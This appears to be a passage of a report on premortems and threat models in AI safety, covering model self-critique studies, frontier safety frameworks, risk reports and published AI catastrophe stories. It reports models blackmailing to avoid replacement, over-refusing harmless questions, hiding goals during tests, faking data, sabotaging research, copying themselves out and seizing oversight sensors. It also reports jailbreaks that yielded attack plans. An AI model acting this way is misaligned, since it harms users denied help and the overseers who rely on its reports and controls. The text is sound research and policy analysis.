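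It is therefore better to use the model late. Everyone writes alone and reads out their reasons as usual. The facilitator then gives the model the plan and the list, and asks which steps, people and conditions nobody has mentioned. At the hospital, its answer might be that all the reasons concern patients who can read English. The team treats this like any other reason on the board. Using the model first has the same effect as a senior manager giving an opinion before the writing starts.

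Some teams will also want the model to play absent people, such as the patient or the supplier. This may produce good questions, but Boyarskaya and colleagues argue that developers cannot include the people they mean to help just by hypothesizing about them. To learn how a 78-year-old reads the instructions, the hospital can ask someone that age.

### Models that run a premortem on their own answers

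Researchers have also tried having models imagine how their own answers could cause harm. In *InvThink*, a model lists possible harms, analyses their consequences and sets constraints on its answer before responding. Asked about fever medicine for a two-year-old, for example, it might list the risk of giving an adult dose, identify liver damage as a possible consequence, and rule out naming a dose without knowing the child's weight.

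The simplest version is only a prompt. In a test on requests that would breach professional ethics in finance, law or medicine, other models scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The three steps reduced the average score by 32%, from 3.22 to 2.19. However, just telling the model to be safe reduced it to 2.62, achieving more than half of that reduction.

The researchers also trained models to use the three steps, with examples written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded safe answers. For comparison, they gave the same models ordinary safety training, without the list of harms. The average scores were:

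| Model | No safety method | Three steps in the prompt | Ordinary safety training | Training in the three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.15 | 2.38 | 2.17 | 1.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.38 | 2.17 | 1.87 | 1.53 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 3.12 | 2.02 | 1.62 | 1.22 |

Training in the three steps gave the best score every time, but ordinary training produced about four-fifths of the improvement. Imagining harm may not account for all of the remaining fifth, since the models were also learning from Gemini's examples. The pattern was similar in simulated offices where a model acting as an agent might blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. Qwen 3 8B took a harmful action in 7% of trials with no safety method, 2% after ordinary training and none after training in the three steps.

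An experiment in the appendix tests the central idea more directly. The researchers rewrote the training examples so that the model listed positive goals instead of harms, keeping the prompts and total length the same. They then trained one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B on each version, without reinforcement learning. The copy that listed harms was no safer than the one that listed goals. But both refused nearly everything, including 98% of a set of harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference. It remains possible that a model benefits from any careful preparation, whether or not it involves imagining failure.

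Excessive refusal is a problem for the full method too. After both stages of training, Qwen 3 8B still refused 36% of those harmless questions, and it refused 32% when the researchers penalized needless refusals. A hospital could not use an assistant like that, because worried parents often ask harmless questions that sound dangerous.

### Plans and forecasts

The results are clearer when a model checks a plan of action. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had six models plan 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 possible actions and 262 objects. They focused on latent failures, in which every step works but the result is unsafe. For example, a robot cuts raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then chops salad on the same unwashed board. The hospital's assistant fails in the same way when the nurse correctly approves a dose at nine and the doctor changes it at eleven.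 The best model produced a faultless plan for only 17 of the 100 tasks. Depending on the model, between 29% and 56% of plans contained a latent failure.

Lu and colleagues then told the models to predict the effects of each action before choosing it, check for hazards, and revise the action if needed. They call this counterfactual foresight. It resembles a premortem, but the model looks for a failure at each step instead of assuming that the whole plan has failed. Counterfactual foresight reduced latent failures per plan from 1.11 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4 and from 1.06 to 0.30 for Claude Opus 4.6. Weaker models improved less. Even with foresight, 46 of GPT-5.4's 100 plans contained some kind of failure.

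The step-by-step checking may not have been essential. When the two models reviewed their finished plans once against a checklist that mentioned food and appliance safety, latent failures fell to 0.40 and 0.26 per plan, about as low as with step-by-step checking. Foresight was much better only at preventing obvious failures, such as picking up an egg with full hands.

In further tests with GPT-5.4, keeping track of the kitchen without looking for hazards left latent failures at 1.13 per plan, while looking for hazards without keeping track of the kitchen reduced them to 0.55. Showing the model examples of earlier latent failures also helped, reducing them to 0.64. When the model could carry out each step and see the result, it made almost no obvious mistakes, but latent failures rose to 1.98. It saw no sign that the board was contaminated, just as a nurse on the ward sees no sign that a patient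 has gone home with the wrong dose.

SIMMER's hazards are familiar to most cooks and follow rules that the researchers wrote. The study therefore shows that models can apply existing safety knowledge much better when told to look for danger, but not that they can foresee new kinds of danger.

A premortem did much less for forecasts. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 a hundred yes-or-no questions about events that year, and compared 37 special prompts with a plain one. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

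Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227. The premortem prompt improved the score by 0.008, which could easily have been chance. None of the other prompts helped significantly either, and two made the forecasts clearly worse.

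The models' forecasts were more confident with the premortem prompt, averaging 15.4 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13.4 with the plain prompt. In experiments with people, premortems usually lowered confidence, but the participants were judging whether a plan would succeed, not answering questions about the news.

A premortem may help mainly by changing the plan, which would explain the difference between the kitchen and the forecasts. In the kitchen, a model that identifies contaminated salad as a possible failure can add washing the cutting board to its plan. One of the forecasting questions was whether a French weather station would be warmer on 15 December 2024 than a week earlier. For that question, a premortem could change only the model's probability estimate.

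A premortem on a forecast could still be valuable if it helped people decide what to watch. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (October 2026) studies whether models can identify in advance what their forecasts depend on. Knowing this would help a project team more than a slightly more accurate forecast, because the team could watch for warning signs. If the success of the hospital's assistant depends on whether doctors record dose changes before the nurse approves the draft, the hospital can measure how often they do, starting before launch.

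## How do AI developers and regulators use imagined failures?

Unlike the hospital, which has one assistant and a few wards to watch, the companies that build the most capable AI models have to decide what to watch for before anyone knows how people will use them. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a document describing catastrophes their models might cause and what the company will do to prevent them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically include conditions for halting development and a timetable for testing models.

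### Threat models and safety cases

No leading developer appears to have published a full premortem of a release, though some may run them privately. Developers publish threat models and safety cases instead.

A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which route, and under which conditions. The hospital's threat model might be that medication lists go out of date, the assistant copies them, and patients take the wrong dose. This covers the woman who fainted on the stairs and every other patient whose dose has changed. But it leaves out details that made her story useful, such as the managers' decision to cut the nurses' checking time.

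A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a premortem, a team instead explains how an imagined failure happened. In its safety case, the hospital could argue that very few wrong doses will reach patients, because the software won't draft from an out-of-date list and nurses catch at least 16 of the 20 planted errors each month.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) is close to a premortem of Claude Mythos Preview. It describes specific pathways to harm, then examines how Anthropic trained the model and whether the model has the abilities it would need to follow them, such as keeping secrets. In a premortem, staff would be told that the model had followed one of those pathways and asked why nobody had stopped it. Assuming failure made people less confident in the flu plan, but nobody has published a similar experiment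 with staff who are about to release an AI model.

### From an imagined attack to a safeguard

Developers have tested models for dangerous abilities for years, but a high score on such a test means little unless someone can say what harm would follow. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by a supporter of such policies, gives as one reason for having them the hope that they would encourage companies to "tie capabilities to threat models".

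Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic still listed as current in early December, presents imagined failures in a table. Each row begins with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Two rows concern chemical and biological weapons, with a different imagined attacker in each.

| | A known weapon | A new weapon |
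|---|---|---|
| Who the attackers are | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
| What crosses the threshold | The model significantly helps them make or obtain the weapon and use it | The model replaces a world-leading specialist, from design to release |
| A test that fits the story | Do people with this training get much further with the model than without it? | Can the model do the part of the work that the team would need the specialist for? |
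| Planned safeguards | Filters on dangerous requests, red-teaming, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and protection against theft of the model | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses, and advice to governments on detecting the likeliest attacks |

The tests in the table follow from the thresholds, but Anthropic doesn't commit to these tests. It says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on how it will decide that a model has crossed a threshold.

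The story determines whom to test, on what task and against what comparison. A model that adds little to a virologist's knowledge could still greatly help a chemistry graduate, so testing it with virologists would give false reassurance about the first threat. For the second threat, Anthropic suggests comparing what attackers could do with the model to what they could do if the best AI available were still that of 2023. If it compared each new model with the previous one, every model might seem to add little, even as the total help to attackers became enormous.

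The story can also leave out some possible attackers. Two graduates and a dishonest laboratory technician, for example, would know more than the people in the first column but have far less money than those in the second, so neither test would quite fit them.

Safeguards can fail even when no one attacks them. Anthropic's filters are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A team imagining an outsider who tricks the filters would have had little reason to ask whether they were switched on for contractors. An FMEA team that listed every place where people use the models would have been more likely to ask.

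OpenAI uses thresholds too. In September 2026 it decided that Astra had become its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards for the release. So crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a project, and it may more often lead people to adjust the plan, as Kahneman guessed of premortems.

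Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses imagined failures to set its thresholds. In the September 2025 version, staff study how a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum ability it would need to play a part. When a model reaches one of these thresholds, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. For thresholds concerning AI research, it also reviews a safety case before its own staff use the model on a large scale.

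### A threshold with no attacker

Some thresholds are much harder to test. Anthropic fears that AI could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. It will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automated research.

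Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold improvement:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in one would be an improvement of

9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models. As AI does more of the research, recent years provide less evidence of how fast people would have progressed on their own, so the first baseline becomes harder to estimate just when the company needs it.

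A doubling that has already happened is also a late warning sign. It helps that Anthropic would act on a doubling it only expected, and the company says that earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible. The hospital's planted errors are one such sign.

### Arguing that a failure is unlikely

Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, the company must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is 186 pages long. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, lists its three threat models as misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, and describes the misalignment analysis as the most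 formal.

That analysis consists of eight claims. One is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic gives four kinds of support for this:

- its experience with earlier models
- attempts to produce misalignment deliberately through training
- an examination of how it trained the current models
- tests of their behaviour

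Four kinds of evidence are reassuring if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. But a model that could hide its goals during tests might also mislead Anthropic about its current behaviour, and earlier models might have done the same. The evidence from current behaviour and the evidence from earlier models would then both be wrong for the same reason.

Anthropic has less confidence in its second line of defence, its safeguards, which it considers only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist. The argument therefore relies heavily on the misalignment being absent.

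The seventh claim is "Threat modeling is sufficient". The rest of the argument depends on it, because evidence about the listed pathways can't rule out a pathway that nobody listed. The hospital could also have left a pathway off its list. Every claim in its safety case was true on the day the doctor halved a dose after the nurse had approved the draft, but the patient still went home with the wrong instructions.

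Anthropic acknowledges that its analysis could be wrong in several ways. For example, models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. A language model may well notice a gap that people have missed, but if the claims about misalignment are false, Claude's review is suspect too. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

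Anthropic has raised its estimate of the risk its models pose. In a trial report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low", but in August it raised the rating to "low", according to The Next Web.

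OpenAI is more cautious about the term "safety case". In September 2026 it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". The company doubts it can yet match the rigor of the aviation and nuclear industries, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

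### Reviews before staff use and release

A developer that waits until just before public release to review a model may be too late to prevent some failures. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes scenarios in which AI agents sabotage research inside the company or copy themselves to outside computers. These failures could happen while the model is still in training or only staff are using it.

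eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its safety rules, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during an internal test. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese newspaper's summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

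OpenAI worries about different failures at each stage, so it relies on different safeguards. During research, it depends mainly on isolating and monitoring the model rather than trusting it to behave well. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, internal messages and source code, and OpenAI watches especially for the model leaking confidential information. After release, the company also has to deal with users who want the model to cause harm.

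Before its staff use a new model, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. It also replays records of earlier work by its coding assistant, Codex, to see how the new model behaves. A replay of ordinary work may be harder for a model to recognize as a test than an invented emergency. Replays can also reveal problems nobody thought to test for, but only in the kinds of work staff have already done.

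Anthropic's August report also describes a review before internal use. The company's policy gives the final decision on a Risk Report to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer", who then inform the board and an independent trust. The policy requires explicit approval from the board and the trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway. As in Klein's original procedure, the people who judge the list of failures are also responsible for the project.

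There are some checks on their judgment. At least 200 employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic must also get an outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information that matters. The reviewers must know how safety tests can mislead and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

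According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This goes well beyond adjusting a plan, but withholding models from the public does not address METR's concern about what they might do inside the company.

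### What official texts require

In its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to document the likelihood and size of each possible impact of a system, drawing on past uses, public incident reports and the views of people outside the team. The framework is voluntary, as is the accompanying playbook, which suggests ways to do this. The hospital could follow them by holding a premortem that includes a patient, but it could also use an FMEA.

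The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring failure stories. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write scenarios for each "systemic risk" it identifies. These risks must include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company uses the scenarios to work out how the harm could come about. It has some freedom to decide how many to write and how detailed to make them.

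The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, whether or not they sign the voluntary code. The code gives them a recognised way to show that they are doing so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. New York's RAISE Act will also require published frameworks from 1 January 2027.

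California's approach gives legal force to a developer's own account of what could go wrong. The law defines which catastrophes count but leaves the developer to work out how they could happen. A developer that identifies fewer ways may have fewer commitments to meet. The definition also covers only foreseeable risks, which could make companies wary of candid premortems. After a disaster, a written premortem might help show that a company had taken care, or that it had known of the danger and gone ahead.

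OpenAI uses one document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for both the Californian law and the EU code. The framework covers released models, but covers models used internally only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy.

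### Too few failures, too much confidence

One criticism of the frameworks is that they are based on too few imagined failures. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says it focuses on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an Oxford-led review, begins with a wider range of harms, including deceptive content and biased outputs that deepen inequality. Anthropic has no thresholds for either of these harms.

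Anthropic replies that it deals with other harms through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society. It wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophe. This is reasonable, since a team that tries to prevent every failure may run out of time for the ones that matter most. But the choice of catastrophes still depends on which dangers seem most vivid to its staff, and those may not be the most likely ones.

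The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, made a more basic criticism in April 2025. It argued that the frameworks imply unjustified confidence. A promise to add safeguards at a threshold is reassuring only if the company has thought of the right threat, its test detects the dangerous ability in time, the safeguard is ready, and it works. Someone who is 90% sure of each of these, and thinks they are independent, should be only about 66% sure of all four:

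0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

Nobody knows the real figures, and the four are probably not independent, because a company with careful staff is more likely to get all of them right and one in a hurry may get several wrong. The calculation still shows why a series of sensible steps can deserve much less confidence than any one of them.

The developers have become more open about this. Anthropic writes that it cannot guarantee the safety of a technology that may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and does not commit Anthropic to following those recommendations if other companies don't. Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped while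 others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that honesty about these limits is better than commitments a company will not keep. It welcomes the Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

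Anthropic's argument about competitors is a strong reason for regulation but a weak reason to trust a company's own decision to go ahead. Every developer can believe its rivals are less careful, and if they all act on that belief, none of them will stop. Anthropic says that outside bodies should probably decide which safety arguments are good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators working inside companies. He also hopes publishing detailed risk analyses will help the public oversee developers.

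A premortem could help these outside evaluators find gaps in a finished safety case. They could suppose that a catastrophe has happened even though every claim about the listed pathways was true, and write down how it happened. Anthropic already asks its own experts to look for gaps in a draft Risk Report, but they can answer that they found none.

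## What have published failure stories about advanced AI contributed?

Outside evaluators could draw on the accounts of AI catastrophes that researchers have been publishing for years. Unlike the hospital's team, these researchers can't change the plan themselves, so their stories can prevent a failure only if a company, a government or another researcher acts on them.

### Working back from a terrorist attack

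The nearest thing to a public premortem on advanced AI is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. They suppose that terrorists have used AI in a major cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ask which mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could have contributed. Their analysis starts from current evidence about mistakes at different stages of a model's life, rather than from whatever reasons occur to people, as in Klein's version. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that a real attack could prove wrong.

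In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper said the team hoped to help prevent the attack or, if it happened anyway, to speed up a better-informed discussion so that it would not happen again. Premortems don't usually prepare for the aftermath, but doing so makes sense here because a major attack could lead to unpredictable and heavy-handed regulation, as an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warned. Lawmakers in a hurry would at least have a list of mistakes that researchers had drawn up calmly, though they might not use it. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* examines several kinds of disaster that might shock governments into action, and concludes that quite possibly none will produce an adequate response.

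The Harvard team urges AI companies to act decisively now, because the choices that companies and governments are already making will largely determine what happens. Casper expects a very large attack to involve either a poorly safeguarded closed-weight model or an open-weight one, which suggests that the choices that matter most are about safeguards and the release of weights. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps its parameters private, so it can watch for misuse and strengthen the safeguards after release. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can then get round its built-in safeguards by training it further. The decision to publish such a model is therefore the developer's last real chance to prevent an attack. A distributor, such as a website that hosts models, can take down its own copy but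 not the copies people have already made.

Closed models evidently need better safeguards too. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026), published in December, reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Juelich also worked on the premortem. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan, but the companies meant their models to refuse such requests.

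The team worked from outside the companies, which limited what it could find. An outsider could hardly have guessed at the time that Anthropic's filters were not running on its contractors' chats.

### Scoring the predictions

Casper counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The team took these figures from laws on frontier AI. Scorers can use them to tell easily whether an attack was large enough, but not whether AI enabled it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software, and that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Most attackers will then have used AI for something, as most people will. Scorers could therefore count only attacks where an official investigation finds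 that AI gave the attackers help they couldn't easily have got elsewhere.

The nine predictions concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which companies already concentrate on. Breaking Defense argues that companies should treat conventional threats as similarly important. If the first attack above the threshold is conventional, the predictions won't apply to it, even though AI will have contributed to the sort of disaster the team wanted to prevent.

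The prediction about closed and open models also needs to be more precise. Nearly every model is one or the other, so the prediction depends largely on the words "poorly safeguarded". After an attack with a closed model, almost everyone will call its safeguards poor because they failed. To make the prediction testable, scorers need to define "poorly safeguarded" now. For example, they might require that independent testers had got round the safeguards within a day at some point in the three months before the attack.

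If the team attached a probability to each prediction, scorers could use the Brier score, where lower is better. A prediction given a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while one given 60% scores 0.16 or 0.36. Scorers should also compare the results with other people's forecasts, since a correct prediction that everyone made is little evidence that the premortem helped. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of prediction) that already forecasts AI catastrophes and smaller harmful events. The panel could answer the nine questions too.

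Even so, a single fact about the attack could make several of the nine predictions right or wrong together, so they amount to fewer than nine separate tests. If no attack happens, nobody will know whether the predictions were wrong or the warning prevented it. Scoring the predictions on smaller attacks and foiled plots as well would provide some evidence without a disaster.

### Stories in which nobody means harm

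Researchers who study misalignment have mostly written about disasters that no human wants. One of the fullest is by Christiano (2021), *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the goal developers train for, and not in a system's failure to learn it. The story goes roughly like this:

1. Companies and armies hand factories, investments and weapons design over to AI systems. People can no longer judge the work, so they judge the results.
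2. Some of the results are false. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an automated factory colludes with its auditors.
3. People respond sensibly. They penalize AI systems for any fraud that comes to light, and add more sensors and more auditors.
4. AI systems come to build and run the sensors too. Their training has taught them to make sure nobody ever reports a problem, which is not the same as making sure there isn't one.
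5. No country can stop alone without falling behind militarily, and people can't tell real warnings from false ones.
6. The systems take control of the sensors. Every report is now perfect, and people are dead or powerless.

The fourth step is the story's main contribution. A careful engineer would make each repair in the third step, but together the repairs train AI systems to optimize for the reports. The hospital's managers made a similar mistake on a small scale when they took a falling edit rate as proof that the drafts were improving.

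Christiano deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so the story was not a forecast. He said that thinking through such stories might change his mind. He also suggested variations in which AI systems are hiding quite different goals, society falls into disorder much earlier, or the change takes thirty years, which would give people more time to solve the problems. He expected some people, for example at MIRI, to find his main version very implausible.

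Writers on alignment still link to the story, including in a July 2026 podcast about a security incident at OpenAI. Its early steps have matched real events better than its ending has. In 2026, Pazzanese reports, agents built by four leading AI companies broke into hundreds of business and government systems. People discovered those breaches, but the story's most worrying claim is about what happens after developers have trained away the failures they can see. Incidents that people have noticed can't settle whether that claim is true.

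Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI policy, later told a less orderly story in which society prepares very little and stumbles into catastrophe. He wanted to help readers picture what could happen and left most of the arguments to his other essays. In one episode, an AI system fakes data to make its new algorithm look better than the old one, and people use the algorithm for a while before discovering that it's no better.

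A reader objected that a company could easily prevent this by having an ordinary program test the algorithm and record the results. Karnofsky replied that such checks are slower and more complicated than giving an AI system a computer and letting it do the job, so companies would be increasingly tempted to skip them. This argument is more useful than one about whether AI is dangerous in general, because it concerns a particular step, and a company can find out who is right by looking at how its own staff use AI.

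### Choosing stories by rule

Christiano and Karnofsky wrote the stories that seemed important to them, while Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a rule to choose theirs in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. Mengesha and colleagues want to identify what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, and they argue that preparing for the most likely crisis is unwise. Pandemic flu topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations for it did not anticipate people spreading a virus without symptoms and worked badly against COVID-19.

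They take four kinds of crisis and vary three things in each:

| Kind of crisis | What varies |
|---|---|
| Loss of control of an AI system | Whether few or many people have the AI; whether the harm is tangible; whether AI has begun improving itself |
| Concentration of power | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the user has authority to use the AI this way; whether the AI acts without human approval |
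| AI and biology | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether the user has authority; whether few or many people have the AI |
| AI and cyberattacks | Whether anyone intends the outcome; whether few or many people have the AI; whether it acts without human approval |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations per row, and the full design has 32 scenarios. The finished library has 28 or 29, since the paper gives both figures. The advantage of the rule is that it requires stories few people would think of writing. For example, half of the combinations in the biological disaster row require an accident, whereas most people who imagine such a disaster think of an attacker. Some of these accidents involve people who are authorized to use the AI.

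The team then asks of each scenario which government capabilities would help, whether officials could improvise them in time, and whether anything could replace them. So far it has rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, and it treats the results as illustrative. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the government needs 12 of the 13 at once. The most widely useful capabilities are mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries. Mengesha and colleagues therefore recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Both steps are cheap, and governments can take them before anyone agrees which crisis is most likely.

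The rule is also biased toward crises with a clear trigger or tangible harm, which the team preferred because they show when a government should step in. Christiano's story has no such moment, because by the time anything visibly goes wrong, people have already lost the ability to respond.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) allow for this slower kind of disaster in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They trace how harmful AI activity could affect the real world, spread, defeat attempts to stop it, become a catastrophe for civilisation and leave no way to recover. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, showing that AI could wreck the world economy does not show that it could kill everyone, because people are scattered across the world and some could survive without modern institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki call their paper a failure-mode analysis, but they don't score failures as an FMEA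 team would or estimate how likely extinction is.

They also describe a route with no sudden catastrophe, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back. They count three outcomes as existential: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The total probability is then:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome, given catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe)

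Suppose a sudden catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and a 10% chance of becoming existential if it does, which adds 0.2% to the total existential risk. If the slow route has a 0.5% chance, the total is 0.7%, and anyone who imagined only sudden disasters would have missed most of the risk. The numbers are invented, but they show why leaving out the slow route is a serious mistake.

### One chain, many routes

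Splitting a story into steps can mislead people in another way. Suppose an analyst finds that a disaster requires six steps, each with a 60% chance of following from the ones before:

0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047

A risk of about 5% may sound tolerable. But this is the probability of one story, and there may be others. With ten independent routes of the same kind, the chance that at least one ends in disaster is:

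1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰ ≈ 0.38

If a company then completely blocks the one route it imagined, the risk falls only from 38% to 35%.

On the other hand, nobody can check a story that has no steps or see where to interrupt the failure. An engineer can't act on "AI takes over," but she can check whether "people judge the work by its results because they no longer understand it" is true of her own company. Naming the steps also shows where routes overlap. If all ten routes require that nobody shuts the system down in time, halving the chance that nobody does halves the whole risk. Sienicki and Sienicki say that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that route, but that analysts must also examine other routes and shared weaknesses before saying anything about the overall risk. The steps are a good guide to what to watch and block, but multiplying their probabilities together makes the risk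 look lower than it is.

Researchers can also test a story on a model when its steps are named. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes 20 scenarios that each combine a bad motive, an ability that could cause harm and a way of evading monitoring. The researchers wrote 20 versions of each scenario, making 400 test cases, and set out the risky behaviour to expect in each scenario. A model could still fail in a way that none of the scenarios covers.

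### Asking insurers for a price

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the US government to have insurers estimate the cost of imagined AI disasters every year. They base the idea on a programme that began in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, to share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks between the government and insurers. Each year the US Treasury writes a detailed scenario and asks insurers how large the losses would be and who would pay them. The 2026 scenario combined a physical attack on data centres with a cyberattack on a cloud provider.

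All but small insurers must take part, and at least 90% respond. The estimated losses from one imagined attack, on nuclear power plants, were more than $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers have the statistical skill that wargames usually lack, and that the exercise has improved with repetition. They accept that losses from AI disasters may be harder to estimate, because one disaster could set off others around the world, but note that in 2001 people also thought terrorism was uninsurable.

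They also hope the exercise will calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible catastrophes. It is hard to see how, because insurers estimate the loss if the attack happens, not the chance that it will. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 100, but only $10 million a year if it is 1 in 10,000. An insurer can't set a sensible price without knowing which probability is closer to the truth.

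CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation safety, to show how often AI causes losses and how large they are. The two proposals would work well together, because insurers could use incident data to price common failures and scenarios to roughly estimate the cost of disasters that haven't happened.

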